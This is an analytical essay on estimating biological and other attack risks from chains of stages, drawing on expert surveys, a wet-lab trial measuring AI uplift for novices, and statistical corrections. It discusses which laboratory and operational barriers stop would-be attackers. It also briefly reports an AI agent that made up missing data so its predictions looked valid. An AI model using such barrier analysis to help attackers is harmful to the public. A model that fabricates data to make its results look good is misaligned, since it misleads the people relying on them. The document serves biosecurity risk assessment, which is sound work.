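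A 2005 survey of experts shows a similar pattern. The US senator Richard Lugar asked 85 security experts about attacks over the next ten years. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) quotes their average estimates as 29.2 per cent for a nuclear attack, 40 for a radiological one, 32.6 for a biological one and 30.5 for a chemical one. Combining these as if they were independent gives an 80 per cent chance of at least one attack. The NZ Herald reported that the experts said 70 per cent when asked for that chance directly. They may have thought that the same conditions would lead to several kinds of attack. Averaging could also produce the gap by itself, if some experts were pessimistic about all four kinds and others about none.

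Harms gives the example of someone who breaks the next century into years and gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving advanced AI in each one. Over the century, the 1 per cent yearly risk compounds to a 63 per cent chance of disaster. But by 2093 humanity would have survived for decades, which is evidence that the danger in that year is lower.

### Which parts of the charge apply to attacks

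Because the stages depend on shared capabilities, failing to condition each stage on success at the earlier ones is the most serious problem for attack pathway estimates. The tendency towards middling probabilities is less of a problem, and can even raise the estimate instead of lowering it, because many stages of a serious attack are very hard. If 1 per cent of actors could complete the laboratory work and a cautious expert says 10 per cent, the estimate comes out ten times too high. Mueller's list of twenty barriers is long enough to be open to the original complaint, but Righetti's chain has only two main stages between starting an attempt and carrying out an attack.

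Whether an estimate needs to include other routes depends on what it is estimating. Righetti's model can leave out state programmes and theft from a laboratory because it covers only very small groups who make a virus themselves. Reading its result as the total risk of a deliberate epidemic would be the mistake that Yudkowsky describes.

### Fewer and broader stages

The mildest remedy is to merge stages that depend on the same thing. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a version of this for AI forecasting agents. The agent starts from a base probability and lists the factors that should change it, then revises, merges or drops any that share an underlying cause. Without this check, the agent could count a shared cause more than once, because its formula multiplies the odds by a number for each factor. If the odds are 1 to 99 and two factors each double them, the probability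 rises from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, but if both factors reflect the same cause, it should rise only to about 2 per cent.

Merging stages corrects only for correlation between the stages that are merged. In the two-group example, an expert who correctly judged the first two stages together would estimate 7.3 per cent. Multiplying that by the average rate of 17 per cent for the third stage gives 12.4 successes per 1,000, which is better than the 4.9 from multiplying all three averages but still far below the true figure of 52.1. To remove the error completely, the analyst must merge all three stages, and the expert then has to judge the whole attack.

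Broad stages are also harder to connect to evidence, because an expert who gives one estimate for everything from planning to release has to decide privately how much weight to give a laboratory trial.

### Forecasting the outcome directly

A direct forecast needs no assumption about how stages are linked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year.

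That figure depended on an assumption that later proved wrong. The median expert put the risk at 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but by April 2025 the institute and its partner SecureBio had found that an OpenAI model already did. Readers can see this error only because the researchers asked about that condition separately.

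Later direct forecasts did not rise to match. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median was again 0.3 per cent. The later group may have disagreed with the earlier experts about the test, or given it little thought, and it is impossible to tell which from the median alone. Their answers also varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200.

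The same people predicted the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of the participants with AI would complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. Virologists expected 40 per cent, and forecasters with strong track records expected 16 per cent. When 65 of the respondents learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

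*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) compared direct forecasts with broken-down ones. In the experiment, 96 people in Spain first forecast directly whether three public figures would take certain actions within 30 days, such as Theresa May calling an election. They then estimated how likely success would have to be before the person would act, and how likely it actually was. Three of the four formulas for combining those two estimates beat the direct forecasts, and the fourth did worse.

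This is only weak support for chains of stages. The experiment had three outcomes and no sequence of steps, and one of the successful formulas can't produce a probability below 27 per cent or above 73. Pulling poor forecasts towards the middle may improve them on everyday questions, but it would make an estimate far too high for an event with a one in 500 chance.

### Base rates from similar events

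A count of past attacks would automatically account for every correlation between stages, because each successful attacker has passed every stage. But the count of epidemics caused by terrorists is zero, which is weak evidence about small probabilities. If the annual chance had been 0.15 per cent for 50 years, the chance of seeing no such epidemic would be 93 per cent. At 1.5 per cent a year, it would still be 47 per cent, so the historical record cannot reveal even a tenfold error.

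Analysts can use similar but more common events, but they have to choose which ones. To estimate how many people would attempt an attack, Righetti used past attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, which suggested about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Plots to assassinate US presidents suggested 0.1. Righetti settled on 0.03, roughly midway on a logarithmic scale.

Public records also miss attempts that failed early or that the police kept quiet. For one toxin, Righetti found about 0.3 public incidents a year in the United States, while some specialists believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it. An analyst who uses a base rate from before capable AI systems existed also has to adjust it for the help those systems give attackers, which requires the judgement that the analyst hoped to avoid.

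### Using a direct forecast to check a chain

Chains and direct forecasts are prone to different errors, so comparing them can expose mistakes in either. The comparison is most useful when both cover the same event. Righetti's chain gives 0.15 per cent a year for epidemics started by very small groups, and Righetti's range for deaths implies that about 95 per cent of these would kill more than 100,000 people, or roughly 0.14 per cent a year. This is consistent with Parry and colleagues' median of 0.3 per cent, which should be higher because it covers all human-caused outbreaks of about that size, including laboratory accidents.

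Comparing a chain's estimate with a forecast of a broader event can detect an error only if the estimate is too high. If the chain had given 1.4 per cent, it would clearly have conflicted with the forecast. But a result of 0.014 per cent would also have passed the test, and critics of long chains worry about estimates that are too low.

The forecaster should also estimate the outcome before seeing the chain. Righetti's reviewers estimated each factor, saw the result the model calculated from their numbers, and then gave an "all things considered" estimate of the outcome. Their final estimates were mostly close to the model's, which could mean either that the model was good or that the reviewers had anchored on it. Righetti acknowledges that showing people the author's reasoning risks anchoring them. Bunn's example of a 29 per cent chance of nuclear terrorism in a decade almost exactly matches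 the average in Lugar's survey, but Bunn published a year later and could have known that figure, and the survey asked about nuclear attacks in general, not only terrorist ones.

When the two estimates differ, the analyst can work backwards from the direct one to the stage rates it implies. Suppose a forecaster who has not seen the chain estimates that 5.2 per cent of the actors in the two-group example would succeed, while multiplying the average rates gives 0.49 per cent. If both sides accept 17 per cent for the first stage, the other two rates must multiply to about 31 per cent, or about 55 per cent each if they are equal. The analyst can then ask experts whether people who had passed the first stage would pass each later one more than half the time. If the experts think that rate is far too high, the forecaster has to explain what the 5.2 per cent was based on.

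## Evidence on whether success at one stage predicts success at the next

Researchers can partly test whether people who pass one stage would do unusually well at the next by giving the same people several tasks and counting how many succeed at more than one. If passing is mostly luck, the share who pass both of two tasks will be close to the product of the two pass rates, and if it reflects lasting capability, the share will be higher.

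Very few researchers have collected such data for tasks that resemble the stages of an attack. The best source is Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which reports enough data to attempt an answer, though it was not designed to address this question.

### Joint success in the 2026 laboratory trial

The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked in up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The organisers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked and work on several at once. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

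The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), DNA assembly and production of a harmless virus. The counts below are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Passed DNA assembly | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Passed virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
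| Passed all three | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Predicted by multiplying the three rates | 0.9 (1.2%) | 1.5 (2.0%) |

Nine people completed all three tasks, while multiplying the success rates for each task predicts 2.4. Part of this gap arises because participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. The virus production rate therefore already reflects success at cell culture, and multiplying by the cell culture rate as well counts that task twice.

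If one task must be completed before another, success on the two will be correlated even if everyone is equally skilled. With the internet-only group's pass rates, this requirement alone produces a correlation of 0.33 between cell culture and virus production. The same would happen in any plot where one stage has to come before another, so a correlation between ordered stages is not evidence that actors differ in skill.

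DNA assembly allows a fairer test, because participants could start it without having passed either of the other core tasks.

| Share who passed DNA assembly | Internet only | With AI | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among people who passed virus production | 5 of 9 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Among everyone else | 9 of 67 | 8 of 63 | 17 of 130 (13%) |

People who passed virus production were three times as likely as the others to pass DNA assembly. Nine people passed both tasks, compared with about 3.8 expected if the tasks were unrelated. Chance alone would produce nine or more about 0.4 per cent of the time.

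The numbers are still very small. In the AI group, four people passed both tasks when 2.2 were expected, and chance would produce four or more about 14 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent range for the share who completed all three tasks is 2.8 to 14.5 per cent without AI and 2.0 to 12.6 per cent with it. The link between tasks looks weaker in the AI group, but nine completions are too few to show whether AI weakened it.

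Across both groups, the correlation between passing DNA assembly and passing virus production is about 0.25, with a plausible range of roughly 0.05 to 0.45. For three stages with an average rate of 17 per cent and a correlation of 0.25 between each pair, the beta formula gives 32 successes per 1,000 actors, compared with 4.9 under independence. The plausible range of correlations gives 9 to 63. The trial therefore supports a large correction for linked laboratory stages, but the right factor could be anywhere from about two to about thirteen.

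### Lasting skill or luck

The trial's time limit could link success at different tasks even among people of equal ability. Half of the internet-only group needed more than 45 days of a study lasting about 53 to pass cell culture, and someone who was lucky early on had more time left for everything else. This effect would matter less for an attacker with no deadline. But hours spent on DNA assembly were not available for virus production, which would make the link look weaker than it was.

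Other results from the trial do point to lasting differences between people. Hong and colleagues fitted several statistical models to all five tasks, which included a pipetting test and a measurement task. Some models gave each participant an individual skill level, and others treated everyone in a group as alike. They then tested how well each model predicted individual results that had been left out when fitting it. On average, the best model with individual skill assigned about 7 per cent more probability to the actual results than the best model without it.

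Some of that advantage probably comes from the required task order and from people who failed most tasks because they left early. These models would treat both as differences in skill. Among the people who stayed, the advantage was about 6 per cent, so early departures do not explain most of it.

Higher scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning also predicted success at cell culture. Participants took the test at the end of the study, and each additional standard deviation in score was associated with 1.9 times the odds of passing, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 66 per cent. Prior experience of biology made no detectable difference, but experience varied little because the trial had admitted only novices. Hong and colleagues made these comparisons only for cell culture because too few people passed the later tasks.

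Success also tended to repeat within a task. To pass cell culture, participants had to complete the same cycle of work three times in a row. Seventy per cent completed the first cycle, and 89 per cent of those went on to complete the other two, even though the standard was stricter. If each cycle had carried an independent 70 per cent chance of success, only 49 per cent of them would have completed the other two. DNA assembly showed the same pattern. Twenty-six per cent of participants made one acceptable product, but 65 per cent of those went on to make the two flawless ones required.

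Learning could explain this as well as selection could. If learning is the explanation, an actor who bought the finished product of an early stage would miss the practice that made later success likely.

Repeated attempts also reduce the role of luck. A person with a 20 per cent chance of success on each try has a 36 per cent chance of at least one success in two tries and an 83 per cent chance in eight, the median number needed by Internet-only participants who passed the pipetting test. Luck may decide any single attempt, but the number of attempts depends on an actor's time, money and patience, which carry over to the next stage. Righetti's point that conditioning on a lucky success changes little therefore applies best to stages that an attacker can try only once.

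*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the other large study of novices, does not include the data needed for a second test. Of its 57 participants, 47 typically did one task each, so their results cannot show whether the same people do well at several. The other ten worked on many questions over two months, with and without AI, so their scores could show whether some people were consistently better. However, the paper plots individual final scores for several sets of questions without showing which scores belong to the same person.

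The paper includes a chart of individuals' cumulative scores on a six-part computer-based task. Cumulative scores tend to drift apart even when scores on each part depend only on luck, because an early lead stays in the total. The paper does not report the correlation between scores on separate parts, which would be more informative.

### Persistence and how long skills take to learn

Twenty-five of the trial's 153 participants left early or did not meet the attendance requirement. The published counts imply that four of these 25 passed cell culture, one passed virus production and none passed DNA assembly. Of the other 128, 71 per cent passed cell culture, 17 per cent passed virus production and 20 per cent passed DNA assembly.

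People who stayed were clearly more likely to succeed, but some people may have left because they were failing. Differences in attendance explain little of the link between success on different tasks. Among the 128 who stayed, nine passed both DNA assembly and virus production, compared with an expected 4.4 if success on the two tasks had been unrelated.

The trial probably understates how far persistence links the stages of an attack. The organisers paid participants by the hour, scheduled their sessions and offered a bonus for completing the study, and 84 per cent met the attendance requirement. When nearly everyone persists, persistence can't explain much about who succeeds. By contrast, Righetti assumed that among unpaid plotters working alone, only 32 per cent of those who try for one month continue to three.

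The importance of persistence also depends on how quickly people can learn the necessary skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that inexperience is a weak defence. They object to the term "tacit knowledge" (know-how that is hard to write down or teach) because people use it for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that carrying out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months and diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years. In their view, the simplest kinds of misuse require only the basic skills.

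Jia and colleagues argue that these skills are common, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but not what share of a population would manage it alone, because they count people who succeeded, usually with teachers and a working laboratory, and leave out those who gave up or never started.

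The trial is a better test because it counts the failures. After at most 156 laboratory hours, 55 per cent of the internet-only group had passed cell culture. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that the task would be hard for people without a mentor. The result also supports what Jia and colleagues say about hands-on technique. But only 18 per cent passed DNA assembly and 12 per cent passed virus production, so basic technique did not get most people through the whole sequence in eight weeks.

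If Jia and colleagues are right about the time needed, passing the laboratory stage depends less on starting with the skill than on persisting long enough to acquire it. Actors who pass would then stand out mainly for persistence, which a degree does not measure. They should also do better than average at other slow and frustrating stages, but might be no better at keeping a secret. Existing expertise would matter much more at a stage that requires judgement built up over years, because few beginners would pass it however patient they were.

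### Records of real attackers

Records of past plots might show whether success at one stage is linked to success at the next. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) describes a University of Maryland database of 593 events from 1990 to 2024 in which violent non-state actors pursued or used unconventional weapons. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. About 132 events involved a biological agent, and 28 of them (21 per cent) reached an attack or an attempt, compared with about half of the events involving chemical agents.

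These percentages show how far plots progressed, but not whether the abilities that helped actors at one stage also helped them at the next. The figure for biological agents could be lower because the weapons are harder to make, because less capable people choose them, or because police intervene more quickly. The database also counts events rather than actors, and one actor can account for many events, as when Chinese authorities attributed 22 events in 1998 to a single group.

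The way researchers classify events creates a further problem. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an earlier version of the Maryland data divided events into pursuit, possession and attack, on the presumption that anyone who carried out an attack had completed the lower levels. As in the laboratory trial, the order is enforced, because everyone who uses a weapon must have obtained one, whether or not actors differ in ability.

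The records also miss many failures. Binder and colleagues used only public sources, which are more likely to report an attack than a quietly abandoned plan. All 22 events they attribute to anti-abortion extremists were attacks, probably because abandoned plans went unrecorded. For right-wing extremists, only 2 of 22 events were attacks, perhaps because arrests brought the others to light. *Breaking taboos* notes that the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 433 incidents with unconventional weapons between 1970 and 2017, leaves out plots altogether. Researchers cannot calculate a success rate at any stage from a list of attacks alone.

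When records omit early failures, the overall success rate looks too high. The omission can also hide selection, because a record that begins with serious plots excludes most of the weak actors. Those who remain may be fairly similar, in which case success at one stage would predict little about success at the next. Binder suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do.

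In the database, Binder finds that violent non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skill, and that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely rare and limited to crimes involving insiders. A single job may give an insider training, equipment and an innocent reason to be in a laboratory, which would raise the chance of success at several stages at once.

At least 43 per cent of the recorded attacks, counting all types of weapon, took place during an active insurgency. Insurgents often have more money and a more stable place to work than terrorist groups do. A secure base can help a group obtain materials, make a weapon and avoid the police. But this advantage comes from the group's situation, so members who moved elsewhere would lose it.

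### Money and technical success at Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows why an analyst should not treat money as a general measure of capability. It had great wealth, members with scientific training and several years to work. It killed people on the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995, but its earlier attempts to use biological weapons caused no known deaths.

Aum's money helped at some stages by paying for premises, equipment and staff, and it let the cult continue after failures that would have stopped a poorer group. Binder attributes the surge of attacks in the early 1990s to Aum's activities. But neither the cult's resources nor its achievements with chemical weapons led to success in biological work.

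An analyst who combined money, skill and patience into one score would have rated Aum near the top for every stage, and would have been too confident that its biological laboratory work would succeed. We cannot tell from one organisation how strongly money and technical success are correlated in general. We would need to compare Aum with poorer groups that tried the same thing, and most of those probably failed too early to leave much of a record.

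### Which stages look strongly linked

The evidence is strongest for a correlation between success at different laboratory tasks. In the trial, people who passed one difficult task were three times as likely as those who did not to pass another that did not require passing the first. Statistical models that included individual skill also predicted the results better than models that left it out. For these stages, a modest correlation is a better starting assumption than zero.

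Luck and specialised ability still matter in the laboratory. Of the 23 people who passed virus production, 14 did not pass DNA assembly. An analyst who assumed that anyone able to do one task could do the other would greatly overestimate how many people could do both.

Success in laboratory work probably also goes with success in planning and obtaining materials, since all three benefit from patience and careful organisation. This is a judgement based on what the work involves, because no study has followed the same people through these stages. Money plausibly helps with both obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but Aum's record suggests that it helps less with getting the science right.

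Even the direction of the correlation between success at laboratory work and avoiding detection is uncertain. An insider's job can help with both, but a longer effort also gives other people more time to notice it. The trial and the attacker records are consistent with the small positive correlation that Righetti's adjustment implies, but also with a zero or negative one.

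## How differences between actors change the end-to-end effect of AI help

When actors who succeed at one stage are more likely to succeed at the others, multiplying average stage rates underestimates the chance of end-to-end success, both with and without AI. The uplift is the estimate with AI divided by the estimate without it, so the two errors cancel if AI raises every actor's chances by the same proportion. If AI helps some actors more than others, the calculated uplift can be far too high or somewhat too low, depending on which actors it helps more.

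The table shows this for the two-group example, in which 100 strong actors pass each of three stages with probability 0.8 and 900 weak actors pass each with probability 0.1. It gives the expected number of successes among all 1,000 actors, with the increase due to AI in brackets.

| Effect of AI | Multiplying averages | Uplift | True figure | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.9 | | 52.1 | |
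| Weak actors rise from 0.1 to 0.3 at every stage | 42.9 (+38.0) | 8.7-fold | 75.5 (+23.4) | 1.45-fold |
| Weak actors rise from 0.1 to 0.3 at one stage | 10.1 (+5.2) | 2.1-fold | 53.9 (+1.8) | 1.03-fold |
| Strong actors rise from 0.8 to 0.95 at every stage | 6.3 (+1.4) | 1.29-fold | 86.6 (+34.5) | 1.66-fold |
| Everyone's chance rises by a fifth at every stage | 8.5 (+3.6) | 1.73-fold | 90.0 (+37.9) | 1.73-fold |

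Tripling weak actors' chances at every stage makes each of them 27 times as likely to pass all three. But they produced only 0.9 of the 52.1 successes without AI, so a 27-fold increase adds 23.4 successes. Multiplying the average pass rates exaggerates weak actors' importance because they make up 53 per cent of the people who pass any single stage.

The gap widens as stages are added. With five stages, an analyst who multiplies averages would estimate a 37-fold uplift from the same help, but the true uplift is 1.07-fold.

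AI help for strong actors increases the number of successes by two-thirds, but it is easy to overlook because it raises the average stage rate only from 17 to 18.5 per cent. A trial that recruited from the whole population would need about 10,000 people in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase.

### Help at a single stage

If AI helps weak actors at only one stage, 180 more of them pass that stage, and its pass rate rises 2.1-fold. Only one in 100 of those 180 would also pass the other two stages, so AI adds 1.8 successes.

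Conditional stage rates do not prevent this mistake if the analyst estimated them before AI help was available. Suppose AI helps with the first stage and raises its pass rate to 35 per cent. The actors who pass only because of this help are weak, so the conditional rates for the next two stages fall from 43 and 71 per cent to 26 and 59 per cent. An analyst who still uses the old rates gets 107 successes, about twice the true number.

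Help for weak actors matters much more when they already produce a sizeable share of the successes. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, science graduates account for about a fifth of the attacks that would get through the laboratory and operational stages without AI. The model's future AI system makes them 11 times as likely to complete the laboratory work and twice as likely to try, so they produce 22 times as many such attacks. Even if the system helped nobody else, the total number of such attacks would rise 5.3-fold. An analyst can't dismiss help for novices just because each novice is unlikely to succeed.

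### Why a low baseline inflates the ratio

When AI triples weak actors' chances, multiplying averages gives 38 extra successes instead of 23, a fairly modest error. The estimated uplift is six times too high mainly because the analyst divides by a baseline of 4.9 successes instead of 52.1.

The last row of the table has the opposite problem. Both methods give an uplift of 1.73, but multiplying averages gives 3.6 extra successes when the true number is 37.9. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the number of extra successes, which can't be worked out from the uplift ratio alone.

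Low baselines also make relative gains in experiments look large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, points out that accuracy rose from 5 to 17 per cent. The same 12-point gain from a baseline of 50 per cent would make novices 1.24 times as accurate.

The ratio is also unstable when few people succeed. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the share of people who completed all the core tasks was 0.79 times as high with AI as without it. Two more completions in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the trial's organisers, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", but that confidence should be limited because so few people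 completed the tasks.

### How AI changes the link between stages

The errors in the table follow a simple rule. Call the true end-to-end probability divided by the product of the average stage rates the *correction factor*. Then:

true uplift = uplift from multiplying averages × (correction factor with AI ÷ correction factor without AI)

Without AI, the correction factor in the two-group example is 10.6. It falls to 1.8 when AI triples weak actors' chances, because this makes the two groups more alike, and rises to 13.7 when AI helps only strong actors. If the factor stayed at 10.6, the errors in the estimates with and without AI would cancel. An analyst who estimates the correlation between stages for actors without AI and uses the same value for actors with AI is making a similar assumption, usually without evidence.

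AI acts as a *substitute* for skill if it lets weak actors do what only strong ones could do before, which weakens the correlation between success at different stages. It acts as a *complement* if people need skill to use it well, which strengthens the correlation.

AI can help weak and strong actors at the same time. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that AI agents let a wider range of people use some specialised biological design tools and let experts test far more designs. If AI raised weak actors to 0.3 and strong ones to 0.95, the true uplift would be 2.1-fold, whereas multiplying averages would give 9.9-fold.

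A complement can also create differences among people who used to be alike. Suppose a third of the weak actors are good at using AI and rise from 0.1 to 0.7 at every stage, while the rest gain nothing. The weak group's average rises to 0.3, so a one-stage trial would give the same result as if everyone had risen to 0.3. But the population produces 154.7 successes, and the end-to-end uplift is 2.97-fold instead of 1.45-fold.

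### Whether novices or experienced users gain more

Studies of ordinary work have found mixed results on whether AI helps weaker or stronger performers more. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) cites experiments in customer support, sales and professional writing in which AI helped weaker workers most. It also cites a study of Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI business mentor, in which the stronger performers improved and the weaker ones did worse. Both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different advice to follow.

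Dang and Nguyen attribute the difference to *judgement burden*, their term for the expertise and effort a person needs to tell good AI output from bad. Weaker users gain most when the output is reliable or someone else has checked it, while stronger users gain most when users have to check it themselves.

Their own study supports part of this explanation. A UK university gave students AI-generated study materials, checked by a teaching assistant, for half of an economics course. Marks rose by an average of 2.34 out of 50 compared with the other half of the course and the previous year's students, and about three-quarters of the gain came from the bottom fifth of the mark distribution. But no group received unchecked materials, so the gain may have come from having extra material of any kind. An attacker would also have no teaching assistant to check the output.

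In a small experiment reported in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to predict which employees would leave a company, using an AI agent and data that did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up the missing answers from the same data it then used to predict them, so its predictions looked accurate but meant little. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this flaw.

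Ma and colleagues observed that experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, while novices more often let the agent make decisions. People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were also more likely to produce invalid work. The researchers treat these findings as hypotheses for larger studies. In a staged attack, an unnoticed flaw at one stage could cause failure at the next, so the ability to spot flaws would affect success at more than one stage.

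The effect of AI help may also depend on how much time an actor has. Ma and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI narrows skill differences when time is short but favours experts when it is not. An attacker with no deadline is closer to the second situation, so short trials may overstate how well AI would substitute for skill in a real plot.

There is less evidence from biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It also suggests that AI will improve specialists' speed, breadth and troubleshooting more than it will give them entirely new abilities. By contrast, *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of human decisions made with AI, cites evidence that weaker decision-makers have more to gain from AI advice than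 stronger ones.

Hong and colleagues' trial and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* both recruited only novices, so neither can settle the question. The second study, which was computer-based, does show how far AI can make up for missing knowledge. Novices with AI scored higher than experts without it on three of the four question sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

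Yet AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The paper concludes that the novices were not getting the best out of the models, which suggests that skill in using AI still mattered. The models' higher scores also suggest that this skill would matter less if people let the AI do the work, which is possible for computer-based tasks but much less so for work at a laboratory bench.

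### The same wrong advice at several stages

AI can also make success at different stages correlated by being consistently wrong about a plan. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled actors rely on AI, and half of them choose a plan that the AI misunderstands. These actors pass each of three stages with probability 0.1, and the others with probability 0.6. The average pass rate at each stage is 35 per cent, so multiplying the averages gives about 43 expected successes. The correct expected number is 108.5, nearly all from the actors whose plan the AI understood.

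The figure of 43 would be correct if the AI made the same number of mistakes at random across actors and stages. Consistent mistakes stop fewer attacks because they fall repeatedly on the same actors, who would fail after the first one anyway.

If all 1,000 actors choose the same plan and the analyst does not know whether the AI understands it, this shared uncertainty links the stages, rather than differences between the actors. Testing the AI on that plan could resolve the uncertainty without any information about the actors.

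### What the trial transcripts show

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio and RAND looked for wrong advice in the records of Hong and colleagues' trial. They reconstructed participants' timelines and read their conversations with the AI models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. In that task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the hands-on work. The researchers expected AI to be especially useful for these choices because they needed only a computer.

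In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Many of those 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. Counting them all as correct made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, because only 12 went on to complete the task. The team therefore checked laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

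| People in the AI group | Original count | After checking notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | not separated | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

The new count raises the success rate for the hands-on work from 12 of 56 (21 per cent) to 12 of 29 (41 per cent). Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate "could be as high as 41%", since they can't know how the other 31 people would have done with the right materials and method. Actor selection is one reason for caution, because people who made the right choices may also have been better at lab work.

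If all 60 had made the right choices and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32 per cent) would have completed the task, compared with 18 per cent in the internet-only group. Better advice could therefore have turned a slightly negative result for this task into a 1.75-fold uplift, though the uplift would probably have been smaller if the other 31 people were weaker.

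Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice. The number of people who used the wrong materials (27) doesn't measure how often this happened, because people can misread or ignore good advice. The team also found that the models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled poorly written questions much less well. Turner (2026) quotes the team's conclusion in *November 2026 links* that the tested models gave less help than a leading 2026 model could have.

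Of the three ways AI might affect the link between stages, these findings best support the view that mid-2025 models complemented skill. If a model answers well only when the question is good, people who ask good questions gain more from it, and they can use that ability at every stage. As newer models answer poor questions better and make fewer mistakes, they should increasingly substitute for skill, at least in work that needs only a computer.

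The evidence that wrong advice links the stages is weaker. Wrong advice did hold people back on this task, but to link the stages it would also have to affect the same people at other stages, and these counts cover only one task.

Even with better advice, people would still have to do the hands-on work. Of the 29 people who had the right materials and method, 17 still failed. Turner quotes the team's argument that if hands-on skill really is an insurmountable barrier, biosecurity specialists should pay more attention to insiders and to AI agents that misuse commercial laboratories. Insiders already have that skill, like the strong actors in the two-group example, so a trial of novices would not measure how much AI helps them.

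## Measuring later stages without biasing the comparison

Random assignment makes the AI group and the control group alike, on average, at the start of a trial. If everyone then attempts stage one, the difference in pass rates measures the effect of AI on that stage. The same comparison is biased at stage two if only the people who passed stage one attempt it, because AI has changed which people passed.

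Suppose a trial follows two groups of 1,000 actors, each with the usual 100 strong and 900 weak. AI raises weak actors' chance of success at stage one from 0.1 to 0.3 and doesn't change anyone's chance at stage two.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong actors who pass stage 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Weak actors who pass stage 1 | 90 | 270 |
| Strong actors who also pass stage 2 | 64 | 64 |
| Weak actors who also pass stage 2 | 9 | 27 |
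| Pass rate among those who reach stage 2 | 73 of 170 (43%) | 91 of 350 (26%) |

AI had no effect at stage two, and 18 more actors got through both stages with it, but a researcher who compared only the people who reached stage two would conclude that AI cut their success rate by 17 percentage points. A larger trial would make this estimate more precise but no less biased. The bias can also hide real help. If AI had also tripled weak actors' chances at stage two, the pass rate there in the AI group would have been 41 per cent, and AI would still have looked slightly harmful.

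Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their laboratory trial cannot cleanly separate the effect of AI on a single task from the effect of who attempted it.

### People who would reach the stage either way

Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients die before the end of a trial. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) gives an invented example of a drug that raises quality of life by 200 points among patients who would survive with or without it. Yet the drug looks harmful when all survivors are compared, because they average 700 points with the drug and 750 without it. The drug also keeps some sicker patients alive, and their low scores pull down the treated group's average.

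The remedy is *principal stratification*, a framework that Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002. It sorts people by what would happen to them under both conditions, including the one they did not get. For stage one of the example, assuming that AI never causes anyone to fail, the types are:

| Type | Strong | Weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pass with or without AI | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Would pass only with AI | 0 | 180 | 180 |
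| Would pass only without AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Would fail either way | 20 | 630 | 650 |

Random assignment cannot change a person's type, so a comparison within the first row is fair. Those 170 actors pass stage two 43 per cent of the time in either group, which correctly shows that AI has no effect at that stage. But nobody can identify these actors, because each actor attempts stage one either with AI or without it, not both. If an actor passed with AI, we can't tell whether they would have passed without it.

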